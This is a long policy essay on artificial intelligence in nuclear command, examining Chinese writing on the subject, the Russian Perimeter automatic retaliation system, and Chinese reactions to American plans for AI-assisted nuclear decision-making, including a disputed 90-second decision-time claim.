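Han Hongtao's 2022 article is explicitly about nuclear systems, but it is speculative. Its title, one of the most direct in the Chinese literature, refers to AI's "potential application and influence" in nuclear combat systems. Yuan (2026) cites it in *China and AI-Military Integration* when distinguishing three places where AI could affect nuclear risk: nuclear command itself, weapons with more autonomy, and conventional systems that share equipment with nuclear command.

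Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors also wrote explicitly about nuclear weapons in 2020. They expected AI to identify attacks more accurately, and they discussed how it could help an enemy find, track and destroy mobile or hidden launchers. The second use is target selection, but they presumably had China's own launchers mainly in mind as the targets.

Other specialists discuss AI in nuclear command as a whole, and they disagree about it. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University, who feared that machine learning could help one country disarm another, also saw ways for AI to reduce nuclear risk. According to Saalman, these included better performance from command systems and from "autonomous nuclear delivery platforms". Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance at SIIS, was more worried. In 2025 Lu wrote that the opacity of AI in facilities such as "nuclear control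 systems" complicates decisions and would make people doubt the system in an emergency.

In Saltini's survey of the five powers, Chinese experts thought AI could predict where an enemy would deploy nuclear weapons, make weapons more accurate, and strengthen nuclear command with situational analysis, "combat guidance" and help with decisions. "Combat guidance" comes closest to strike planning, but it could mean either software that proposes targets or software that only shows a commander where the enemy is.

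Some of this writing is about foreign systems. Yuan lists the uses of AI that Chinese analysts watch for in other nuclear powers: reconnaissance, nuclear command, decision support, more autonomous launchers and autonomous strikes. The Chinese technical paper that Su and Yuan translated has a very similar list but presents the functions as options for any nuclear state.

Yuan also reports some consensus among Chinese experts that no nuclear state has clearly shown that it intends to apply AI to the weapons themselves. The experts expect AI to matter more in the systems around the weapons, from early warning to missile defence. Yuan finds public information on AI in China's own nuclear forces "hard to come by".

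### Options for commanders

The PLA has written far more openly about AI that helps commanders in war generally. In June 2022, *PLA Daily* published an article by Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Qian that called for faster integration of AI into command decisions. Yuan cites it for the expected benefits: faster and more accurate data processing, a better picture of the battlefield, shorter decision times and rehearsal through simulated war games.

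In March 2026 Li Teng and colleagues analysed how AI could improve the "OODA loop", a model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Chinese authors in this field want "intelligent" versions of all four steps, including the decision. They also describe command systems that predict events and simulate how the other side would deploy and fight, which a commander could use to compare plans. Yuan presents this work as being about military command in general.

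Procurement is better evidence of what the PLA wants than journal articles, because a military unit that asks companies for a product usually means to use it. Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the PLA's requests for AI in February 2026. Drawing on their study, Yuan lists the main areas of effort:

- command and control, especially decision-support systems
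- collecting and displaying data, and predicting events across several domains
- selecting targets in the air, at sea and in space, and tracking moving objects
- combining intelligence, including text from open sources
- cybersecurity, jamming and other electronic warfare

None of these tasks is specifically nuclear. The requests also show only what units hope to buy, and those systems may never work or enter service. The PLA is unlikely to advertise publicly for nuclear planning software, so the lack of such requests is weak evidence that it doesn't want any.

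China's traditional nuclear strategy would create little need for targeting software, because cities are fixed targets that planners can choose years in advance. Matching the surviving missiles to targets after an enemy attack would be harder. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to assign twenty missiles to twenty targets, one missile to each. Ordinary optimisation software can find the best assignment in less than a second, once people have decided how much each target matters. A highly automated Chinese planning system might therefore contain no AI in the modern sense.

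AI would be much more useful against targets that hide or move. Yuan quotes a recent study that found China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity and eventually track American submarines around the world. Some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles. If China could find them, software that picked targets for conventional weapons would have part of the American nuclear force among its possible targets.

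The PLA's interest in space targets raises a similar problem, since American satellites that warn of nuclear attack also serve conventional forces. According to Yuan, Chinese thinking about a war over Taiwan covers both the benefits and the risks of striking such dual-use satellites early. The Arms Control Association's 2024 paper describes how software could increase the danger. A program trained on incomplete or faulty data might give too little weight to escalation and recommend a conventional strike on an enemy's nuclear command. A commander who accepted the recommendation would not be deciding to use nuclear weapons, so neither the Chinese nor the American pledge would apply.

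AI for conventional command could also affect China's own nuclear assessments through the joint theatre command posts, as well as through shared radars. Saalman cites a report that these posts, which run conventional operations, would collect, analyse and distribute data from China's newer warning sensors.

### A map of the silence

The table below sorts Chinese statements by task and shows whether each is about nuclear forces, military forces in general or foreign systems. The last column lists subjects on which Saltini and Yuan cite no Chinese text.

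| Function | Official statement | PLA text | Scholarly article | None found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Plans for better strategic early warning, without mention of AI (nuclear) | *PLA Daily* on AI for a better battlefield picture (general) | Han and Wu on recognising attacks (nuclear); AI in other powers' warning systems (foreign) | Who must check the software's conclusion |
| Target selection | Interest in AI for targeting and missile guidance (general) | Procurement requests for targets in the air, at sea and in space (general) | Predicting enemy nuclear deployments (nuclear); AI that could find Chinese launchers (foreign) | AI choosing targets for a Chinese nuclear strike |
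| Strike planning | Command and decision-making as a major area for AI in defence (general) | Procurement requests for decision support (general) | "Combat guidance" and decision assistance (nuclear) | A method for producing nuclear strike options |
| Order transmission | Plans for better command and control, without mention of AI (nuclear) | Experts, some from the PLA, on AI for network defence (general) | Han on command networks that repair themselves (nuclear) | AI checking or relaying a launch order |

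For each of these tasks, officials and the PLA have written about either nuclear forces or AI, but only the scholars in the table combine the two. Saltini lists the official interest in targeting under a heading about the precise delivery of nuclear weapons, which makes it look like nuclear policy. But she also writes that Chinese officials had not directly addressed AI in nuclear weapon systems. The later Lima pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but none of the tasks in the table.

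The last column may omit Chinese work on these subjects, because the surveys could have missed an article in a specialist journal and outsiders cannot read the PLA's internal publications. The surveys' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent searches. Saltini's organisation, the European Leadership Network, commissioned a bibliography of Chinese sources for her study, evidently the one by Su and Yuan, and Yuan later wrote the 2026 paper.

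### Why Chinese officials say so little

The simplest explanation for Chinese officials' silence about AI in assessment, targeting and planning is that they never say much about nuclear operations. Saalman notes that official releases on China's nuclear forces have historically offered guiding principles more than operational detail, and this pattern predates questions about AI. The government does not disclose how officers choose targets, so it would be unlikely to disclose how software does it. Because officials would be equally silent whether every planning office used AI or none did, their silence is almost no evidence either way.

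Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the narrowness of the pledge. In France, too, Saltini found a "noticeable absence" of official discussion of AI in the nuclear field, partly because the French consider the technology immature and partly because their debate about deterrence is conservative. Yet France accepted the "informing and executing" wording in 2022 and referred to it again in its 2026 treaty report. A government can accept the principle without revealing anything about its command system, so China could do the same if secrecy were its only concern.

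China may stay out of declarations on military AI to keep its options open, an explanation Yuan attributes to some analysts. A promise to keep people involved in informing the launch decision could become awkward if China moved towards launching on warning, with only minutes to assess an attack. The best evidence for this explanation would be a Chinese refusal of the principle in private talks, even in wording that had no connection with Washington. Rocket Force purchases of AI for nuclear planning would also support it. But an undefined promise that nobody can verify does not restrict a government much, which weakens the explanation. The United States made the wider pledge while some of its officials expected to use AI throughout nuclear command.

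China may instead have no settled policy. Its specialists disagree, with some listing benefits and others calling for a ban. According to Saltini, Chinese analysts have also described AI as too immature to support nuclear decisions. If that is right, officials have had little reason to decide how to regulate it. Inconsistent answers from different Chinese ministries would suggest that the debate is unfinished. A new PLA textbook that suddenly introduced rules for AI in nuclear planning would suggest that the leadership had been undecided until recently. The disagreement among scholars is only weak evidence that policy is unsettled, because academics can keep arguing after a government has secretly decided.

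Chinese officials may also object to American terms. Su, Wan and colleagues point out that the two countries use "NC3" differently. In China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for understanding the situation, planning, making decisions, and directing and managing forces. Chinese and American officials could therefore agree on a rule for "AI in NC3" and mean different things by it. This problem did not arise with the Lima sentence because it does not use the term.

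The political objection is less convincing than it once was. The "informing and executing" wording began with Washington and two of its allies, but it is also in the 2024 Blueprint for Action on military AI, which Pakistan, a close partner of China, has endorsed. Beijing accepted the Lima sentence after Washington had sought it for years. If American authorship is the obstacle, China should be willing to propose similar limits in its own words. The Defence Ministry's complaint in March 2026 about AI "excessively" affecting war decisions is a small sign of such willingness, though the ministry was talking about the United States. Sun Chenghao's proposal to examine nuclear decisions step by step would give Beijing a Chinese starting point for drafting those limits.

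Secrecy is probably the main reason for the missing details. The other three explanations better fit the narrow pledge, but the public record does not show which of them apply. The 2024 negotiating record would help most in deciding between them. If American negotiators proposed the longer wording and the Chinese struck it out, Beijing probably wanted to keep its options open or disliked the terms. If the Americans never proposed it, the narrowness of the Lima pledge is weak evidence of what China wanted.

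The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* finds it unclear whether either government has taken any steps in line with the Lima statement, so their conduct since then offers little evidence. A new proposal could provide a better test. Yuan reports that experts from the five recognised nuclear powers have suggested a general declaration on keeping a human in the loop when AI is part of nuclear command. The five governments could use the 2022 joint paper's phrase "sovereign decisions", which fits any country's system and does not mention an American president. China could sign that without disclosing its procedures. If it refused, secrecy and American wording would be less plausible explanations, and it would be more likely that Beijing either wanted to avoid constraints or had not yet decided.

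## Automatic retaliation and the Russian Perimeter system

An automatic retaliation system would launch nuclear missiles, or release the authority to launch them, when set conditions are met and without a new order from the leadership. It is meant for a situation in which everyone with the authority to decide is dead, whereas Xi and Biden's pledge in Lima depends on such a person being alive. The best-known example is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand by Western writers, which entered Soviet service in January 1985. There is little Chinese commentary on Perimeter and no public evidence that China has built a similar system.

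### How Perimeter works

The American nuclear analyst Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, first described the system in public, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. The fullest recent account is by a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*. Put together, their accounts give this sequence:

1. The leadership sends a "preliminary command", which makes a later launch order possible. According to Blair, the message contains part of the codes that normally stop lower levels from launching.
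2. Reserve command posts wait for a launch order from the central command post.
3. If none arrives, equipment checks whether contact with the leadership has broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory.
4. If both have happened, a reserve post can issue the launch order itself.
5. Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the order.
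6. Silo-based missiles that have survived launch on receiving the signal, without their crews doing anything. Later versions also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

The Soviet military rehearsed most of the Perimeter launch sequence on 13 November 1984. A mock war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka.

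In Blair's account, leaders would switch Perimeter on during a nuclear crisis, whereas Podvig thinks they would normally wait until the early-warning system had detected an attack. If Blair is right, Perimeter might stay on for weeks, leaving far more time for an error to occur.

One of the reserve posts is Object 1335, a bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show that Russia bought more than 600 kilometres of cable and enough steel for three Eiffel towers for the site between 2018 and 2024. Podvig accepts that Russia made a large upgrade but not that it "reactivated" anything, because a unit history from the bunker shows that the bunker never stopped working.

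### The disputed crew

Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, the exiled opposition figure Khodorkovsky (2026) recounts that Blair's source, Colonel Valery Yarynich, later corrected this account. The command rockets and the missiles they triggered worked without people, but officers in a protected post decided whether to launch the rockets.

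Some Soviet officials wanted to remove those officers. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed imminent and told the enemy. Podvig knows of no document showing that the Soviet system ever ran this way. But Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped modernise it after 2005, has written that it can now work in both "automated" mode, with a person making the final decision, and "automatic" mode.

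Podvig thinks the distinction matters less than it seems. If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do much the same. He worries more about automation earlier in the process, when officers assess the warning and leaders issue the preliminary command.

Officers do not always carry out commands automatically. In the 1970s the Soviet missile force's command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness as the procedures required. The others recognised the error, but they were at peace and had no reports of nuclear explosions. A crew that had lost contact with Moscow and whose instruments showed explosions would have much less reason to suspect an error.

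### Launch on warning and delegated authority

Perimeter is easy to confuse with two other ways of making sure that retaliation happens.

| Arrangement | What sets off the launch | Who decides at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensors report missiles in flight | The leadership |
| Authority delegated in advance | Officers judge that their leaders' conditions have been met | The officers |
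| Perimeter with a crew | Nuclear explosions and lost contact, after leaders have armed the system | Officers in a bunker |
| Perimeter in automatic mode | The same | Nobody |

Blair compared Perimeter with the American practice of delegating authority. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some US commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions are almost the same. With a crew, Perimeter amounts to delegated authority that the officers can't use until the leadership sends the preliminary command.

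Perimeter is also easier to reconcile with no first use than launch on warning is. A false radar track can't trigger it by itself, because it requires evidence of nuclear explosions.

### What Chinese writers say about it

The most detailed Chinese article is Chang Lijun's *俄罗斯如何对敌核反击* (2021), roughly "How Russia would strike back with nuclear weapons", in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News*. Chang writes that Perimeter monitors earth tremors, radiation, air pressure and military radio traffic. If these readings suggest an attack, the system tries to contact the General Staff and then the network connected to the leaders' nuclear briefcases. If neither responds, AI software decides alone whether to retaliate, and, "more frightening still" (更可怕的是), nobody can stop it.

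Chang warns about Perimeter but blames the United States for it. In Chang's account, Russia took the system out of service in 1995 and American pressure caused its return, which Putin announced in 2018, so Washington may have brought the danger on itself. Podvig's evidence contradicts the claimed gap in service, and Yarynich's correction contradicts the claim that software decides alone. A system that checks for explosions and a dead communications line also doesn't need AI in the modern sense. Perimeter counts as AI only under a broad definition like Saltini's, which includes the rule-based programs of the Cold War.

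*俄被曝已重启死亡之手核报复系统* (roughly "Russia reportedly restarts Dead Hand nuclear retaliation system"), carried by the Chinese portal China.com in 2026, summarises the *Sunday Times* version of the Object 1335 story. It describes the bunker and its cost without praising or criticising the system.

Academic and military writers have discussed the danger more than the Russian system. In a Chinese journal of Russian studies, Wu Qiong (2025) of Ningxia University warns that Russia's military use of AI makes accidental war with the United States and NATO more likely and blurs who is responsible for starting one. The article's abstract does not name Perimeter. Another Chinese text, translated by Su and Yuan, warns that AI can't be fully trusted with nuclear weapons because it might choose a pre-emptive strike if it saw a chance of winning. A system limited to retaliation is supposed to rule out that risk.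 The 2021 *PLA Daily* column against automated retaliation is more relevant.

Russia drew attention to the system again in the summer of 2025. According to *Trump deploys 2 nuclear submarines after Russian official's comments* (Heuer, 2025), former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Russia's automatic strike capability in a social media post aimed at Trump, who ordered two submarines to move in response. *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025) reports that the Kremlin then played the matter down. It is unclear how Chinese officials or military media reacted.

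### Why China might want one

The Russian military commentator Mikhail Khodaryonok told the state news outlet Vesti (2026) that Perimeter exists to ensure that an enemy cannot escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leadership before it can order a nuclear strike.

The same reasoning applies to China, in some ways more strongly. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so an enemy would choose when a nuclear war began and could strike Beijing first. Launch authority belongs to a commission that by autumn 2026 had two members. If both died before giving an order, hundreds of surviving missiles might be useless, and an enemy who expected this would have less reason to fear attacking. An automatic system would also let leaders take more time to question an alarm, because their deaths would no longer prevent retaliation.

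Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer an automatic system to a general who can launch without them, but they would still need people to guard and maintain it. In Blair's account, arming Perimeter means sending part of the unlock codes outside the General Staff, and China's leaders have avoided giving subordinates anything similar. They have also preferred to keep warheads apart from missiles, so China would have to put warheads on some of its missiles before an automatic system would be useful.

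The risk of error depends on whether a single cause can trigger both conditions. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false report of a nuclear explosion and a 1 in 100 chance of losing contact with Beijing. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. If whatever causes the false report also cuts communications half the time, the chance is 1 in 2,000, or fifty times as high. Heavy conventional bombing could do both, by shaking seismic instruments and breaking cables. China's sensors also detect radiation and electromagnetic pulses, which would help distinguish bombing from a nuclear explosion, but an accidental explosion of one of China's own warheads could still register as an attack.

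Even after a genuine attack, a system with preset targets could retaliate against the wrong country. Explosion sensors can't identify the attacker, and China has to consider India and Russia as well as the United States. Leaders might reduce that danger by arming the system only during a confrontation with one particular enemy, but a third country could still attack during that confrontation.

China has less drastic options than a system like Perimeter. It already has reserve and rear command posts, and it could add mobile or airborne ones, as Russia has. Podvig regards command posts that can survive an attack as a normal and essential part of any nuclear force. They protect the people in command and their communications links, but they don't determine who may give the order if everyone with authority is dead. A secret line of succession would settle that, but China would have to tell a few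 more people that they might one day control the weapons. China could also launch on warning, with its leaders giving the order before the warheads reached them. If it is moving towards that posture, as the Pentagon believes, it has less need for a system like Perimeter, but its leaders would have to trust the warning.

An automatic system would therefore be useful mainly if an attack killed every authorised person without useful warning. That is less far-fetched now that the commission has two members instead of seven. Even so, naming successors would be much safer than letting sensors decide.

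### What China's official wording would forbid

The table applies China's public statements to Perimeter, first with officers making the final decision and then in automatic mode.

| Official wording | With a crew | Automatic mode, once leaders have switched it on |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | Allowed, since any humans will do | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as the decision |
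| "Relevant weapon systems" under human control (2021) | Allowed | Forbidden, if nuclear missiles are "relevant" |
| "Human suspension at any time" (2021) | Allowed only until the command rockets fly | Forbidden, unless somebody can still switch it off |
| No "unauthorized actions" (2025) | Allowed, if the CMC authorised the crew | Allowed, since the CMC chose the conditions |
| People bear final responsibility (2025) | Allowed | Allowed, though the people responsible may be dead |

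The demand that people be able to suspend a weapon is the hardest for Perimeter to meet. While the command rockets are in the air, crews can't hold back the nuclear missiles that are still in their silos. Crews can hold back ordinary missiles until they leave the ground.

All the phrases except the 2024 Lima sentence come from texts about military AI. A circuit that connects a seismometer to a radio transmitter contains no AI, so China could say that those texts don't apply to it. The Lima sentence would still apply because it does not depend on the technology.

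Its weak point is still the word "decision", because leaders could claim they decided when they armed the system. That would be fair while they were alive and able to cancel. After their deaths, the system would act on a judgment they had made without seeing the situation.

### Is there any sign of a Chinese system?

The evidence that China wants an automatic retaliation system is poor. The Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, an opinion piece, takes China's rejection of American proposals at the Geneva talks in May 2024 as a sign of a "dangerous course". It is doubtful that the talks dealt with nuclear command at all, and six months later Xi accepted the principle of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a firm refusal could have reflected only dislike of an American proposal.

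A more relevant Chinese technical passage, in Su and Yuan's collection, describes launchers with more autonomy as technically achievable and able to strengthen the "autonomous strike capability" of nuclear weapons. The obstacles it lists are reliability, legal and moral objections, and whether the military would trust such launchers. The passage assesses feasibility rather than describing a programme, and a more autonomous launcher might still wait for a human order.

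China has some of the parts of a system like Perimeter, including sensors that detect nuclear explosions on its own soil and an automated network that can send orders straight to launch units. But a country that plans to retaliate after an attack needs both even without such a system. Cunningham found no sign that China's leaders have delegated launch authority in advance, and the Pentagon interprets PLA writings as placing several staffed command posts between a warning and a launch. Both findings concern normal procedure, so they don't rule out a secret system for use after the leaders' deaths.

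Outsiders might not recognise such a system even if they saw a test. In the Soviet rehearsal of 1984, American intelligence tracked both missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test. The public learned the first missile's purpose nine years later.

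## How Chinese authors read American plans for nuclear command

American officials say that AI will help people make nuclear decisions faster, but that people will still make them. Chinese military researchers and strategists take the promised speed seriously but are much less reassured by the promise of human control. Two of them have written that AI could cut the American decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The main public American statements contain no such figure. The underlying worry is more reasonable than this estimate, and much of it also applies to China.

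### What American officers have said about AI

US Strategic Command runs American nuclear operations and is responsible for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Correll has led the command since December 2025, but its clearest statements on AI come from his predecessor, General Anthony Cotton.

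In October 2024 Cotton told an intelligence conference in Omaha that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. He said advanced systems could "inform us faster and more efficiently" (quoted by Saalman), as long as there was always "a human decision in the loop". In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also repeated the 2022 Posture Review's promise about informing and executing the president's decisions.

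Cotton's testimony also indicates that he probably did not yet have AI software in service for nuclear command. He needed data scientists with the right clearances, and he spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the architecture of nuclear systems.

In his Omaha speech, Cotton said that American superiority in AI allows "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", which he considered a gain for deterrence. Chinese strategists have worried for years that the United States could attack China's nuclear missiles with conventional weapons, so they have reason to see closer integration as part of that threat.

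Other officers were more willing to talk about speed. In *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Trevithick (2025) reports that Air Force and Space Force officers said AI could speed up decision-making and the delivery of orders, with people staying "in" or "on" the loop. "On the loop" is a looser standard than "in the loop", which is the only one Strategic Command has promised to meet.

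Correll has so far said less than Cotton did. In March 2026 he told a House subcommittee that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). That summer he argued that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions and coordinate autonomous systems with human control, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Neither remark was specifically about nuclear command. The administration last made a formal promise on that subject in May, when it told the treaty review conference that it would keep a human in the loop.

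Independent accounts suggest that the US is making slow progress in bringing AI into nuclear command. In January 2025, the US military was trying out AI on everything except nuclear command, which had stayed off-limits, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025). In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They mention some work on protecting NC3 from cyberattack, but say the Pentagon gives higher priority to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in the recent operations in Iran.

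Saalman lists Air Force nuclear communications equipment among the American systems that may already use AI, but for diagnostics and "mission assurance", which roughly means checking that the equipment will work when needed. The next uses will probably be closer to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will enter early-warning sensors and decision-support tools first. American warning systems are already semi-automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

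### The 90-second claim

The claim became widely known through a *New York Times* article of 23 November 2026. Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, had reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, civilian and military, and interviewed experts and former American officials. Most of the article concerns the fear that AI will help the United States find and destroy Chinese missiles. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the article does not show that AI can do this.

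The 90-second figure comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, the institute behind the 2013 textbook passage on early launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, quotes them as saying that the United States "could compress" its decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Noude gives a fuller version, in which the United States would do this by building "AI and other technologies" into its nuclear decision systems.

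The researchers described a possible development and attributed it to both AI and "other technologies," which could include faster communications or new satellites. They did not define the decision-making process, and whether the claim is believable or absurd depends on that definition.

The starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes is also odd, because it is about the flight time of a nuclear missile, and detection, assessment, briefing, the decision and the launch must all happen within it. The president's share of that time is much smaller. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. If the researchers took a missile's flight time as the normal length of an American decision, they exaggerated how much decision time could be lost.

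Cutting the process to 90 seconds would mean eliminating 90% of it if it now takes 15 minutes, or 95% if it takes 30. Software could plausibly shorten the computing steps that much. But someone also has to reach the president, explain what is happening, hear the answer and confirm that it came from the president. Even if the computing took no time, these steps would have to fit into 90 seconds.

| What the 90 seconds might cover | What would have to happen in that time | Is it realistic? |
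|---|---|---|
| From the enemy's launch to the president's order | Satellites detect the missiles, officers assess the alert, and the president decides | No; detection alone could take most of it |
| From the first alert to the order | Officers assess the alert, and the president hears about it and decides | Barely, if the president is already on the line and nobody waits for radar |
| Preparing advice for the president | Software combines the reports and ranks the responses | Yes, but the president's own time comes on top |
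| Carrying out a choice made in advance | Someone confirms that the agreed conditions exist and releases the order | Possibly, but the real decision came earlier |

In the first row, even a good warning system may need the whole period to detect the missile, as the Pentagon's estimate for Chinese satellites suggests. American satellites may be quicker, but they can't detect a rocket's flame through thick cloud in the first seconds of flight, and one early sighting would be a very weak basis for nuclear war.

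The second row conflicts with the American rule that both satellites and radars must indicate an attack, because radar would take several minutes to detect a launch from inland China. The United States could reach 90 seconds only by giving up the radar check, and none of the officials quoted above has proposed that.

The third row is therefore the most sensible reading. If the two researchers meant that staff work that now takes many minutes might soon take a minute and a half, they may well be right, and Cotton's talk of accelerating decisions also suggests this. But their claim would then be about how fast the president gets advice, and would have little bearing on how fast the president decides.

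Stanciuc and Noude both report the figure without mentioning an American document, test or exercise behind it. The American statements support its direction but not its size. It is best treated as a worst-case estimate by researchers at a leading PLA institute, whose job includes considering such cases, and it is good evidence of what they are prepared to believe about the United States.

### Why American speed would matter to China

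A faster American response to warning of a Chinese missile launch is dangerous mainly when the warning is false. If China really had launched, its missiles would already be on their way, so its ability to retaliate would be no worse if the president responded in 90 seconds instead of 15 minutes.

The worry makes more sense if the United States is the attacker. If American sensors spotted a mobile missile launcher and it then drove off at 40 kilometres an hour, it would be 30 to 40 kilometres away when the warhead arrived, assuming 15 to 30 minutes for the decision and another 30 for the missile's flight. A 90-second decision would reduce that distance to 21 kilometres. That is a real improvement for the attacker, but most of the delay comes from the flight, and the attacker would still need to follow the launcher and redirect the missile. Faster decisions would help more with a weapon that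 was already close by, such as an armed drone.

Chinese civilian strategists make a broader version of the argument. An article published by SIIS, the Shanghai institute, in March 2025 treats American decisions to put AI into parts of NC3 as a threat to China's second strike, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Its reasoning starts from counterforce, meaning attacks on the other side's nuclear weapons:

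1. The United States puts AI into parts of its nuclear command system.
2. This makes American counterforce attacks more effective.
3. China then needs a "strong strategic deterrent system" (强大战略威慑力量体系) to be confident of retaliating.
4. It responds by making its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences, and an arms race follows.

The second step is doubtful for much of what the Americans have described. Software that diagnoses a faulty radio or keeps hackers out of a command network makes American retaliation more certain, but it doesn't help destroy Chinese missiles. Better warning of a Chinese attack doesn't make an American first strike more accurate. The step holds for systems that connect sensors, target lists and weapons. The SIIS argument would be stronger if it were about these systems, which mostly belong to conventional command and intelligence, where the Pentagon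 is adopting AI fastest.

A Chinese planner could answer that the separation between conventional and nuclear systems is artificial. Cotton himself wants conventional and nuclear capabilities to work together more closely, and outsiders can't see which network a piece of software runs on. This reply is fair, and American analysts give the same reason for distrusting China's dual-use sensors.

Chinese authors do not all share these fears. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, whose CISS report contains some of the most pessimistic Chinese reasoning about pressure to strike first, also wrote that instability caused by AI was "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level. Better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about a rival they don't trust, and a country could strengthen its silos to survive a first strike.

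Some of their other remedies look more dangerous than the problem they are meant to solve. They suggested that a defender could attack the enemy's detection devices, use adversarial networks (AI that can generate misleading data) or deceive the enemy about where the defender's forces are. If those devices also helped to warn Washington of a nuclear attack, blinding or fooling them could cause the hurried American decision that Chinese authors fear.

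| Question | What Americans have said | What worried Chinese authors assume |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the work? | A gap to bridge (Cotton, 2025); a back seat at the Pentagon (Scharre and Depp, 2026) | Far enough along to plan against |
| What does AI speed up? | The information and advice that reach a person | The decision as a whole |
| What is the extra speed for? | Better human decisions and stronger deterrence | Striking before China can respond |
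| What does the human do? | Takes part in informing, making and executing the decision | Approves what the machines have prepared |

The real disagreement is in the third row. If a missile will land in 20 minutes and software cuts the staff work from ten minutes to two, the president's time to think rises from ten minutes to 18. The president could also use the same software to order a launch after three minutes. Cotton's phrase "accelerate human decision-making" fits both uses, and a foreign planner cannot check which one he wants. Chinese authors assume the more threatening use, as military planners usually do, and American planners would probably assume the same about China.

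### Why the promise of human control does not reassure

Taken together, several Chinese texts make roughly the following objection to American promises. The United States promises that a person will decide whether to order a strike, but China's safety depends on how soon that person could order one and on what information. AI changes both before the person is asked to decide. The United States could therefore keep its promise completely and still become more dangerous to China.

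As a criticism of the Lima sentence, this is right, because a president who approved a launch after spending a minute with one machine-written summary would have complied with it. The wider American promise to involve a person at each stage has a similar gap, since it doesn't specify how long the person has. An officer would count as in the loop whether checking an assessment took five seconds or five minutes.

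American officials also have doubts about the phrase. Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, wrote in *War on the Rocks* that the directive deliberately avoids the word "loop" because it falsely suggests that people supervise a weapon continuously from launch to impact. Saalman notes that nuclear policy still uses the term. Chinese readers can reasonably ask what it means for a warning centre if the Pentagon finds it misleading for a guided bomb.

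But this objection concerns a danger that the promise of human control was not designed to address. The promise is supposed to prevent a launch that no person chose. However it is worded, it cannot guarantee that Chinese missiles would survive an attack that an American president did choose. For their survival, China has to rely on its own silos, mobile launchers and submarines, or on an agreement to limit forces. Chinese authors who treat the two dangers as one understate the promise's value.

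Other Chinese experts evidently value it, since Sun Chenghao and Jiang Tianjiao both used it as the starting point for their proposed red lines. According to Saalman, Chinese technical papers on American military AI also include statements about the importance of human control over nuclear decisions.

### American replies

Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, partly conceded the Chinese case when he told Buckley that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had made a similar point in a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association. He welcomed the agreement that AI must not authorise a launch, but thought it "overshadows a more complex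 and less understood challenge", the spread of AI through the rest of the command system.

The Chinese authors and these Americans largely agree about where AI will matter, but they disagree about American intentions. Reiner and Shanahan worry about an American leader who is misinformed, while the concern in the SIIS article is a leader who is well informed and aggressive. Safeguards against misinforming a leader would do little to restrain an aggressive one. If anything, a Chinese planner would fear error-free American software more than software that made mistakes.

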